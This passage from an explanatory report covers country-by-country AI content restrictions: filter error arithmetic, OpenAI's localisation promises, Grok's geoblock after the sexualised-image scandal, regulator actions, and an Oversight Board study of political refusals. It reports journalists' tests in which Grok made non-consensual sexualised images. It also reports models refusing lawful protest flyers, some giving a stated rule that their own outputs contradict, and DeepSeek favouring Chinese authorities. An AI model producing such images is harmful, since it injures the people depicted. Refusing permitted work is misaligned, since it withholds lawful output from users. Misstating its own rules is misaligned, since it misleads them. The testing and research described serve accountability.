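| Using another model | High if the provider must maintain a second model | Low | Nothing, unless the product names the model | Easy while the usual model is available |
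| Changing the system prompt | Low | Medium, because the model must interpret it | Usually only a refusal or a changed answer | Very easy |
| Filtering | Medium | Adjustable, and the provider can measure it | Usually a block, sometimes with a reason | Easy |
| Post-training | High | Good for language and tone, poor for narrow bans | Only the answer | Easy to restore an old version, hard to remove one habit |

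### How the errors add up

A filter for one country can fail because the provider misplaces the user or because the filter misjudges the request. An invented example shows how these errors combine. Suppose that people in a country make 1,000,000 requests for something its law forbids. The provider correctly locates 98% of them, and its filter catches 95% of those:

- Correctly located: 1,000,000 × 0.98 = 980,000
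- Stopped by the filter: 980,000 × 0.95 = 931,000
- Answered despite the law: 1,000,000 − 931,000 = 69,000

Of these 69,000 requests, the provider missed 20,000 because it had the wrong location and 49,000 because the filter failed.

People elsewhere make 10,000,000 similar requests, which are lawful where they are. The provider wrongly places 1% of these, or 100,000, in the restrictive country. The filter stops 95% of those, so it blocks 95,000 lawful requests. That is more than the number of unlawful requests that pass, even though the provider misplaces a smaller share of the foreign requests, because there are ten times as many of them as requests from the restrictive country.

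The next table changes one part of the example at a time. Its last two rows assume the provider has two signals, such as IP address and account country, that are each as accurate as the original and have unrelated errors.

| Change to the example | Unlawful requests answered | Lawful foreign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69,000 | 95,000 |
| The filter catches 99% | 29,800 | 99,000 |
| The provider locates 99.8% correctly and misplaces only 0.1% of foreign requests | 51,900 | 9,500 |
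| The filter applies to everyone in the world | 50,000 | 9,500,000 |
| Either of two signals is enough to apply the filter | 50,380 | 189,050 |
| Both signals must agree | 87,620 | 950 |

A better filter more than halves unlawful answers but slightly increases overblocking, because it also blocks more lawful requests from users whom the provider has placed in the wrong country. Only better location data reduces both errors. At 99.8% location accuracy, which MaxMind claims for its products, nearly all the remaining unlawful answers result from requests that the filter misses.

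The provider must also decide what to do when the signals conflict, as they do for the tourist. The filter blocks her poem if a Thai IP address is enough to trigger it, but not if her account must also be Thai. Most of the laws described so far penalise unlawful output but not excessive caution, so a provider that fears a fine has reason to apply the filter whenever either signal points to the restrictive country.

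The example leaves out lawful requests inside the country. Suppose its residents also ask 5,000,000 permitted questions on the same subject, such as for a history lesson. If the provider correctly locates 98% of these questions and its filter wrongly stops 2% of those, it blocks another 98,000 lawful answers. Better location data would not help these users, since the provider already knows where they are.

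The example also assumes that location errors are random. People who want forbidden output have a reason to disguise their location, so the provider will probably get their location wrong more often than it does for ordinary users.

### OpenAI's rules for localisation

In May 2025 OpenAI began to offer governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, through a programme called OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025). *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 6 February 2026, sets out the company's position on how far a government may reshape ChatGPT's answers.

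OpenAI's Model Spec sets out "red-line principles" that apply everywhere its models are used. They forbid using the models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. They also forbid using them to manipulate people, exclude groups in a targeted or large-scale way, or erode participation in civic life. A further principle commits OpenAI to protecting users' privacy.

OpenAI makes additional promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the "substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it will state in the response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI will also mark anything it adds.

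The Model Spec of October 2025 prohibits localisation from overriding the more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's February post leaves that exception out of the ban on changing facts, but the promise to mark legal omissions makes sense only if the law can change an answer.

Omitting facts can also make an answer misleading, even if every remaining sentence is true. Suppose a Russian user asks ChatGPT whether same-sex couples raise children as well as other couples do, and the answer includes the objections but leaves out the studies that found no difference. A notice would warn the user that something was missing, but the answer would still be one-sided. OpenAI could avoid this by refusing the whole question and naming the law.

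OpenAI's promise of a notice "in each model response" is easier to keep when a filter applies the legal restriction than when post-training does. If a filter stops an answer because of a Thai rule, the software can identify that rule and display the matching notice. If post-training has taught the model to avoid the subject, there is no separate step to trigger a notice, and the model may give a bland answer without any sign that the law affected it. To keep the promise, OpenAI therefore has to handle legal restrictions mainly through filters or explicit instructions.

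OpenAI's notices would also be less public than the legal requests Twitter published, because OpenAI has promised to inform only the user who receives the answer. Researchers could collect the notices by asking many questions from many countries, but that would be slower than reading a public list.

In March 2026 OpenAI described a further commitment in the Model Spec never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. It also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that the document describes only the model, not the product's other layers, such as monitoring. The Model Spec therefore does not show everything that happens to a request from a particular country.

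### A version for the government of the UAE

On the same day as OpenAI's post, Albergotti reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

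That hope conflicts with the rule that localisation must not change the balance of facts, if the rule applies. OpenAI promised to follow the rule in products it offers directly to consumers, and a chatbot for civil servants may not be one. For organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, the *Model Spec* only encourages administrators to follow the same principles. It also treats objectivity as a default that developers can override with explicit instructions. The red lines would still apply, but it is unclear whether a chatbot that favours the monarchy would count as manipulation.

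People in the UAE would keep access to the global version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI planned to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction applied. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law. This message would give the real reason for the refusal, but a badly designed filter could also trigger it for a lawful question.

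OpenAI has a commercial interest in good relations with the UAE. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in an October 2025 sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. This gives outsiders a reason to want evidence that OpenAI has not relaxed its rules for the UAE government, though it does not show that OpenAI would do so.

The relationship has since extended to education. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* lists the UAE, Kazakhstan and Jordan among the first eight partners in a programme that offers AI tools adapted to teaching and learning. All three states restrict political speech, so history or civics lessons there could test OpenAI's promises.

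### The Estonian school version

OpenAI's February post named one localisation pilot, in Estonia. The collaboration began a year earlier, when OpenAI (2025) agreed to provide secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu, its version for educational institutions. According to *Estonia* (2025), a report from Eurydice, the EU's network on education systems, the national programme, AI Leap, was to start in September 2025 with about 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. The plan for 2026 was to add another 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers by including vocational schools and new tenth-grade students. In November 2026 Eurydice reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education.

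OpenAI says that the Estonian version incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes an app that the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted together from ChatGPT Edu. The app has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

Estonia's case shows that a small country can have a leading model adapted to its needs without training its own. The case provides little evidence about legal censorship, because the published aims are educational and the government has not asked for answers that follow a political line. Students there may never see the notices OpenAI promised.

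OpenAI has continued to sign agreements with governments. In its partnership with Chile, announced on 17 November 2026, OpenAI emphasises the use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and support for start-ups.

### What other providers disclose

Google discloses much more about which functions are available in each country than about how its filters differ between countries. Developers can look up whether they may edit an uploaded video in Switzerland, but Google's Gemini Omni documentation mentions regional filters only in a four-word parenthesis and does not list the differences. If a request fails in Zurich, the developer may not be able to tell whether a Swiss rule or a worldwide one caused it.

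Terms of service provide some further evidence of how providers handle national differences. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had published by November 2025. All five prohibit illegal activities and endangering children, but they vary in how they account for differences between countries. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law, and applies this definition everywhere, as it does its watermark. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, refers to the age of 18 or the minimum age in the user's country.

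xAI's terms say less about content. The comparison found no specific ban on sexually explicit material, although xAI does prohibit compromising people's privacy and child safety. The terms send disputes to courts in Texas, while DeepSeek's send them to Hangzhou. Such clauses tell users where they would have to sue, but not which country's speech rules the model follows. X did announce a geoblock on some of Grok's image edits in January 2026.

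Meta has received less attention in these comparisons. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines six AI services from the perspective of an EU consumer but leaves Meta and xAI for later work. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers both companies, but it examines how providers handle personal data, not what their models may generate. It reports that some providers publish separate privacy documents for different jurisdictions, and that providers sometimes replaced the name of a specific law with a broader phrase, which makes it harder to see which law prompted a change.

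Pandit and colleagues found that all six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, make users responsible for outputs without explaining how the model works. The providers promise 30 days' notice of changes to their terms but reserve the right to change the service itself without warning. A new filter for one country would normally be a change to the service, so the tourist could get her poem on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday without notice. Under the provider's terms, she would still be responsible for what she did with the poem.

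## Do country-by-country blocks work?

Grok's geoblock has had more public testing than any other on an AI model. In January 2026, after users had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, X restricted some requests everywhere and others only where the result was illegal. Revealing images soon became much rarer among Grok's public posts. But journalists in Britain, where the geoblock applied, could still make them in other parts of the service.

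### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs with requests for @Grok to undress the people pictured or put them in bikinis. The @Grok account posted the edited pictures in the same threads, where anyone could see them.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an early study for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud collected the images without selecting for content and used a Google model to classify them. About 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed that group by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire.

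He also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. That fits the complaints about strangers' photographs. However, only about a quarter of the posts asked for an image, and the data can't show who had consented.

Most of the images came after this sample. According to The Decoder, the number surged from 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images and judged 12,995 of them sexualised, which scales up to about three million of an estimated 4.6 million images. Its figure is higher partly because it includes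 men and children.

The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, from which the group estimated a total of 23,338. The exact figure is misleading because, with so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age could widen it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the estimate as a minimum, writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

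Hourly counts vary even more. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reported that in December the detection company Copyleaks had estimated about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute. The trend grew quickly between the two counts, but the researchers also counted different things.

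### What X restricted, and where

X first put the responsibility on its users, announcing on 3 January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (NPR, 2026). On 9 January it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Subscribers had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). A women's group called the restriction the "monetization of abuse" (WIRED, *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*).

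Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January, the first country to do so, and Malaysia followed the next day. Both governments said the pornographic material was unacceptable, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Blocking the whole chatbot also stopped people from using it for tasks such as translating a letter, and it did nothing about pictures of Indonesian women that users made abroad. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that X announced new restrictions within days, and that officials in Malaysia and the Philippines then lifted their blocks. The blocks put pressure on the company, but how much they contributed to the new restrictions is unclear, because Britain was also threatening a ban and California had just opened an investigation.

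X announced two restrictions on 14 January. The first applied worldwide. X stated that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. The second was a geoblock that prevented users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes both passages.

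An edit starts from a photograph, while a model can generate a picture of a famous person from a name alone. The most natural reading of the announcement is that nobody could have the Grok account edit a photograph of a colleague to show them in a bikini, but people in some countries could still ask it for a new picture of a film star in one. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* interprets the announcement this way. The Record found the overlap confusing and could not tell which capability X was blocking. Kurtenbach (2026), in the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, treated the editing limit itself as applying only in some countries.

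The restrictions also covered different products. As written, the editing limit applied only to the Grok account, which replies in public. The geoblock applied to that account and "Grok in X", the chatbot inside the social network. Neither explicitly covered Grok's own app and website. An X spokesperson told WIRED that they understood the geoblock to apply to "both its app and website", but "its" could refer to X or Grok.

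X did not list the countries where it considered such images illegal. The United Kingdom was one, according to TechSpot (2026), because of its law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. That offence took effect only in February, so X acted early. British users who asked for such an image got the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image", so they could not tell from it that the restriction was national.

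A company that blocks images "where it's illegal" has to decide for itself where that is, even for borderline cases such as an opaque bikini. It also has to update its blocks as laws change. The Dutch court order came in March and the EU ban in December, so a geoblock based on January's laws would already be out of date.

### What testers could still make

In late December about half of the images in Grok's public posts showed people in minimal attire, and by 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%, AI Forensics found. X announced its restrictions late on 14 January, so it had probably begun tightening Grok earlier. The limit to paying subscribers can explain a fall in the number of images, but it would lower the share of revealing ones only if subscribers made different requests. A new filter or instruction is the more likely cause. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with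 millions of sexualised images in days* reports that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

AI Forensics' figures are the best evidence that any of the restrictions worked, and they support the worldwide restriction. They cover images posted on X as a whole, so they can't show whether users in Britain faced tighter limits than users in Texas.

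Outside the public account, the results were much worse. The table shows the tests that journalists ran in January.

| Tester | Date | Location | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtenbach | 15 January | California for the bikini images | "Edit image" button on X; Grok's app and website | Editing was open to free users, and a free account could make bikini images |
| WIRED | Mid-January | UK and US | Grok's website | Grok removed clothing from pictures of two men |
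| The Verge, as reported by TechSpot | Mid-January | UK | X's apps and website | Grok undressed real women and put them in sexualised poses |
| Reuters, as republished by The Independent | 14–16 and 27–28 January | UK and US | Grok chatbot | Grok made sexualised images in response to 74 of 98 requests |
| CBS News | 26 January | UK, with simulated locations in the US and Belgium | X for verified users; Grok's app | Grok put a consenting reporter in a transparent bikini |

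The tests in Britain mostly had the same results as those in the United States. The Grok product a user opened affected what they could make more than their country did. The Belgian result is weaker evidence than the British one, because CBS only made its connection appear to come from Belgium, and X might have treated an account opened in Belgium differently.

Reuters ran the largest test. Nine reporters submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok made a sexualised image in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of those cases the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the image would be used to degrade them. A second round produced 29 sexualised images from 43 requests. Reuters could not say whether Grok had changed between rounds, and with samples this small the lower rate could be due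 to chance. The reporters did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts, so many of the images may have been lawful in the United States. Reuters also did not report results separately for the two countries, which would have measured the geoblock most directly.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request when Reuters gave them the same or nearly the same prompts. Refusal is therefore technically possible, at least in the easy case where the user admits that nobody consented. But according to NPR, WIRED found in December that Google's and OpenAI's image tools could also put people in bikinis. When the user doesn't mention consent, a model has much less information for deciding whether to refuse. In the CBS test, Grok replied that it was treating the edit as fiction because it did not know who was in the photograph.

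Grok Imagine, the image generator on Grok's own website, went further than X and could produce full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok in January and found that the overwhelming majority contained such material, which Desmarais (2026) reported as proof that the restrictions had not ended the problem. The brief does not explain how the group chose the conversations, and some of the people in them may have been invented or consenting adults. But the sample also included deepfakes of politicians and images of people who appeared to be minors, which AI Forensics reported to the French authorities.

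Later checks found other kinds of gaps. A reporter from The Verge got Grok to undress pictures of himself in its app, on its website and through the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Those images may date from before the restrictions, so they are better evidence of how xAI removes old pictures than of what Grok would still make.

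### What the regulators have done

By early December, neither the British nor the EU regulator had reached a decision. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case against X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, initially examining illegal content and children's access to pornography. It found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed the problem, which had little to do with Grok. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

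Ofcom was still gathering evidence at that point and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases a court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

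The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok and whether it submitted a risk report before adding Grok's functions, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

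She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The DSA case, like X's restrictions, covers Grok on X but not the standalone app. A Commission spokesperson told CBS News that this is because the law regulates only designated platforms. AI Forensics warned that harmful functions could therefore remain on Grok's website while enforcement concentrated on X. The new EU ban on sexual deepfakes narrows this gap, since it applies to AI systems whether or not a social network hosts them. Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than enforcing existing ones, but the DSA gave the Commission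 little to enforce against the standalone app.

In the United States, the states have been the most active. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later ordered X and xAI by letter to stop generating non-consensual explicit images. His office later told Reuters that the inquiry was "still very much underway", and no California lawsuit over these images is known. Another 35 state attorneys general wrote to ask xAI how it would prevent such images.

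The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and its parent company SpaceX on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). The states blame choices made in building Grok, including a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If they win, the company could have to change Grok itself, though it might try to limit even that change to Virginia and Oregon. Before its stock-market listing, SpaceX estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million, Clubic reported.

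The other main proceedings are the Amsterdam case in which Offlimits won an interim order and the criminal inquiry in Paris. Among these authorities, only the Dutch court has imposed a ban backed by daily penalties, and it acted for one small country within three months of the first images.

### Why a border leaks

Most of Grok's failures in January happened because X had not geoblocked some of its products, so users in Britain could reach them without hiding their location. A company could fix that by applying its geoblock to every product, but pictures and people would still cross borders.

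The simplest way around a country-level block is to travel. A man who lives in Seoul can make a sexual deepfake of a colleague while visiting a country that permits it, then fly home with the file on his phone. South Korea also punishes possession, so he may be committing an offence when he lands. A law that banned only making such images would be much less useful against a file brought in from abroad. Other users stay at home and disguise their location. They tend to be the most determined, so a geoblock works worst against the people most likely to do harm.

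A leaky block can still stop many others. AI Forensics stresses that Grok's users did not have to bypass any safeguard, since a short, plain request was enough. Much of the abuse was casual, and people who join a trend with a one-line reply may give up when the request fails. Such a block would probably have prevented much of what happened in early January, even if it would not have stopped a stalker.

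A geoblock on generation restricts who can make an image based on their location, but it doesn't stop people in the blocked country from seeing images made elsewhere. One person in a country without restrictions can make an image, and thousands of people in other countries can see it minutes later. Grok's public account made this worse because it published each picture as it generated it. To keep people in Britain from seeing the picture, X would also have to withhold the post there, which Twitter introduced a way to do in 2012.

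British law places that duty on the platform wherever the image came from. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. One such measure is hash matching, in which software turns a known image into a short digital fingerprint and the platform blocks new uploads whose fingerprints match. According to AI Forensics, X uses hash matching for known child abuse material and works with StopNCII.org, which shares the fingerprints of intimate images.

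Hash matching works well against a stolen photograph that keeps reappearing, because the image stays much the same. It is weaker against a generative model, which can make a new picture of the same woman every few seconds. Each picture needs its own hash, and somebody has to find and report it first. Platforms can also use classifiers to detect nudity in new images, but these cannot determine whether the person consented.

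Selling model access to businesses creates another gap, because the model's provider may see only its customer's server. Suppose a developer in Ohio offers a photo editor to customers in Paris. If the provider applies French restrictions only to servers or accounts in France, the Parisians get the American version. The same rule blocks too much when a developer in Paris can't offer customers in Ohio an edit that is legal there. Google's ban on editing uploaded videos, which applies to developers in Europe, could have both effects if Google checks only where the developer is.

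A provider can reduce this leak in a few ways. It can require its business customers to pass on each user's country, but it then depends on their honesty and the quality of their location checks. It can make them promise by contract to obey local law, which mostly shifts the blame to them. Or it can apply the filter to all business traffic, which extends one country's rule to business users everywhere. For sexual deepfakes, many providers would choose the last option, since few legitimate customers need them. Filtering political satire this way would block far more legitimate use.

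Providers cannot enforce country-by-country blocks on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. The provider receives no request, so it cannot check the user's IP address or filter the output. A download page can refuse visitors from certain countries, but anyone who has the files can copy them to others. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, which are the same in every country and can be removed by retraining.

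An open-weight developer has to restrict a model for everyone or for no one. Governments that want something in between must prosecute users, restrict the sites that host dangerous versions, or make platforms remove images the model generated. Each of these measures covers only one country, but none requires the model to detect where it is running.

### Ofcom's request for stronger powers

Another weakness of a geoblock is that the company can switch it off. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service only while the service is breaking the law. If a foreign website blocks British visitors, the breach ends and Ofcom no longer has a case for an order. The company can then readmit those visitors at any time.

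Ofcom asked for this to change in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 6 October. In *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) proposes letting courts make pre-emptive orders against services that have geoblocked the UK or gone offline but "could easily be made available again". Courts could also order a service disrupted over an unpaid fine, even if the company now blocked British users. Interim orders would require less evidence than they do now. An order could extend to copies of a site without a new hearing, and Ofcom might get the power to demand urgent action without going to court first.

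Unpaid fines explain much of the request. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies were small and based abroad, and some had chosen where to register to make enforcement harder. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily because they usually have assets in Britain. For a company of X's size, the ordinary fine is probably the greater threat.

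The obvious objection to a pre-emptive order is that it would act against a service that is obeying the law. Blocking British users is a legitimate way to comply, and a small foreign forum may do it because it can't afford British legal advice. If a court could cut off its payments anyway, the forum would have less reason to block British users. The letter proposes no limits specific to this power, so its use would depend largely on whether courts thought the service was likely to return and the order was proportionate.

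An order requiring internet providers to block the site would also be a geoblock, but controlled by the state instead of the company. The company could not quietly lift it, but British users who disguised their location could still reach the site, and images made there could still make their way back to Britain. Orders against payment companies and advertisers may do more because they reduce the site's income wherever its users are.

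### What a geoblock leaves to the victim

The day after X announced the new restrictions, the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called them "not enough", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026). Victims have good reason to distrust a geoblock, because a man in another country can still make the image and send it to a woman's employer in Dublin.

How much an Irish geoblock protects a woman or girl depends on where the people who target her live. Suppose 100 people each try to make one sexual image of her, and a filter stops 95% of the attempts it checks. If 80 of them are in Ireland, a filter that applies only there prevents 76 images and leaves 24. If only 20 are in Ireland, it prevents 19 and leaves 81. The same filter applied worldwide would prevent 95 in both cases. A schoolgirl targeted by classmates is probably closer to the first case, and a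 politician to the second. AI Forensics recorded the language of requests to Grok but not the country, so its data cannot show which case was more common.

The argument for keeping each law within its territory is that countries disagree about what to prohibit. South Korea's offence can cover a picture of a clothed person, and China has no exception for parody. If every national rule applied worldwide, an American cartoonist would have to follow both, although neither legislature answers to American voters. The CJEU relied on a similar argument when it declined to make Google remove links outside the EU. Musk went further and called the campaign against Grok's images an "excuse for censorship". NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), which reports his remark, concludes that the episode shows the need for international regulation.

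The argument against worldwide filters is strong for insults to a king but weak for a realistic nude of a private woman. Many countries now ban sharing such images without consent, and a worldwide filter would take very little from people in the others. A worldwide filter is harder to justify for swimwear, where the laws differ and some edits are political jokes. X's choice in January was therefore only partly odd. It applied its worldwide rule to edits of real photographs, which are the most likely to hurt a private person, and a geoblock to newly generated pictures, which more often show someone famous. Its larger mistake was to leave its other products outside the worldwide rule.

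A restriction can also depend on who the victim is rather than where the user is. The Dutch order protects residents of the Netherlands in this way. In a High Court claim filed in June, the British MP Jess Asato seeks a restriction that would protect only her. She is asking for "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her, Stanciuc reports. Her claim alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law.

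Protecting one named person everywhere would restrict far less speech than applying all of English law everywhere. But Grok would have to recognise Asato's face in any photograph a user uploads. xAI would need to keep a record of her features and compare it with the faces of everyone in users' pictures, most of whom never agreed to that. A ban on undressing any real person without proof of consent would avoid the face search, but it would apply to everyone in the world.

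## Do one country's speech limits reach users elsewhere?

One country's speech restrictions can also lead a model to refuse lawful requests from users in other countries. In the Oversight Board's July 2026 study, the broadest test of the problem so far, several leading models refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand for a user who connected from Australia, where printing such flyers is legal.

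### The Oversight Board's test

The Board's researchers compared ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly ever use them.

In March 2026 the researchers sent seven requests about each place to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the authorities had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against them. Another asked the model to justify violence against the authorities, and the last asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

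Each request had four versions per place, aimed at an office such as the king, a named person, an institution such as the Chinese Communist Party, and the government as a whole. The researchers ran each version five times, for a total of 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 14,000 requests. Technical failures removed 476, leaving 13,524 responses.

The requests went through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services from an Australian internet address, with the optional content filters switched off. Software classified each response as a refusal or an answer, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Flyers that were favorable or neutral toward their target counted as refusals. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

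The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.8 to 27, because the sample included only ten places.

*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a 45% refusal rate for China. Taiwan had the fifth-highest rate, above one of the restrictive places, despite its strong protections for speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5%, respectively. Taiwanese law can't explain this difference. The models may treat anything close to Taiwan's dispute with China as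 sensitive, though the study did not test this.

The average also conceals large differences between models. The table shows how often eight of the ten refused to write a flyer or limerick.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
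| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

An app built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have written all of these flyers and limericks, while the same app built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have refused almost a third of those about restrictive places. The app's users would probably not know which model they were using.

### Flyers against named leaders

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but its flyers against Trump contradict this.

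Gemini 3 Pro, which had cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, refused four of the five requests for flyers against the Thai king by name and all five for flyers against the king of Cambodia. Its reasoning mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté for almost all the requests about the two monarchs. Llama 4 Maverick declined to criticise Xi Jinping because such material could be seen as "sensitive or illegal in certain jurisdictions, including China".

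The severity of a country's speech law does not reliably predict what a model will refuse. Turkey makes it a crime to insult the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan.

### Opinions about governments

The opinion questions showed no such gap, with the models declining 41% of them for both groups of places. The models declined more than 90% of the requests involving violence, with little difference between the groups.

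When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of permissive places, but also more likely to find no good reason to protest against the governments of restrictive ones. The danger of protesting helps to explain this apparent contradiction, since a response can advise against protest without approving of the government. Of the 232 responses that found no good reason to protest in a restrictive place, 133 (57%) mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) for permissive places.

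DeepSeek's models were an exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56. R1 favoured Turkey's government in only 2% of its answers, so it did not favour governments in general.

### What the test leaves open

The study does not demonstrate geofencing, because all the requests came from one country and there is no second group of users to compare. It also does not show that a government ordered any of the refusals. The requests were only in English and bypassed the companies' consumer apps, which may add their own instructions and filters. The researchers also used a system prompt to instruct every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have made refusals rarer.

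The wording of the flyer request also matters. The Board first told models that there was a protest in the place concerned, such as Thailand or Saudi Arabia, and then asked for the flyer. A model normally receives the text of a request but not the sender's internet address, so it could reasonably infer that the flyer was for use in Bangkok or Riyadh, where carrying it is dangerous. The Board illustrates its concern with demonstrators in Brisbane who want to speak out about China or Saudi Arabia, but it never asked for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane, which models might have been more willing to write.

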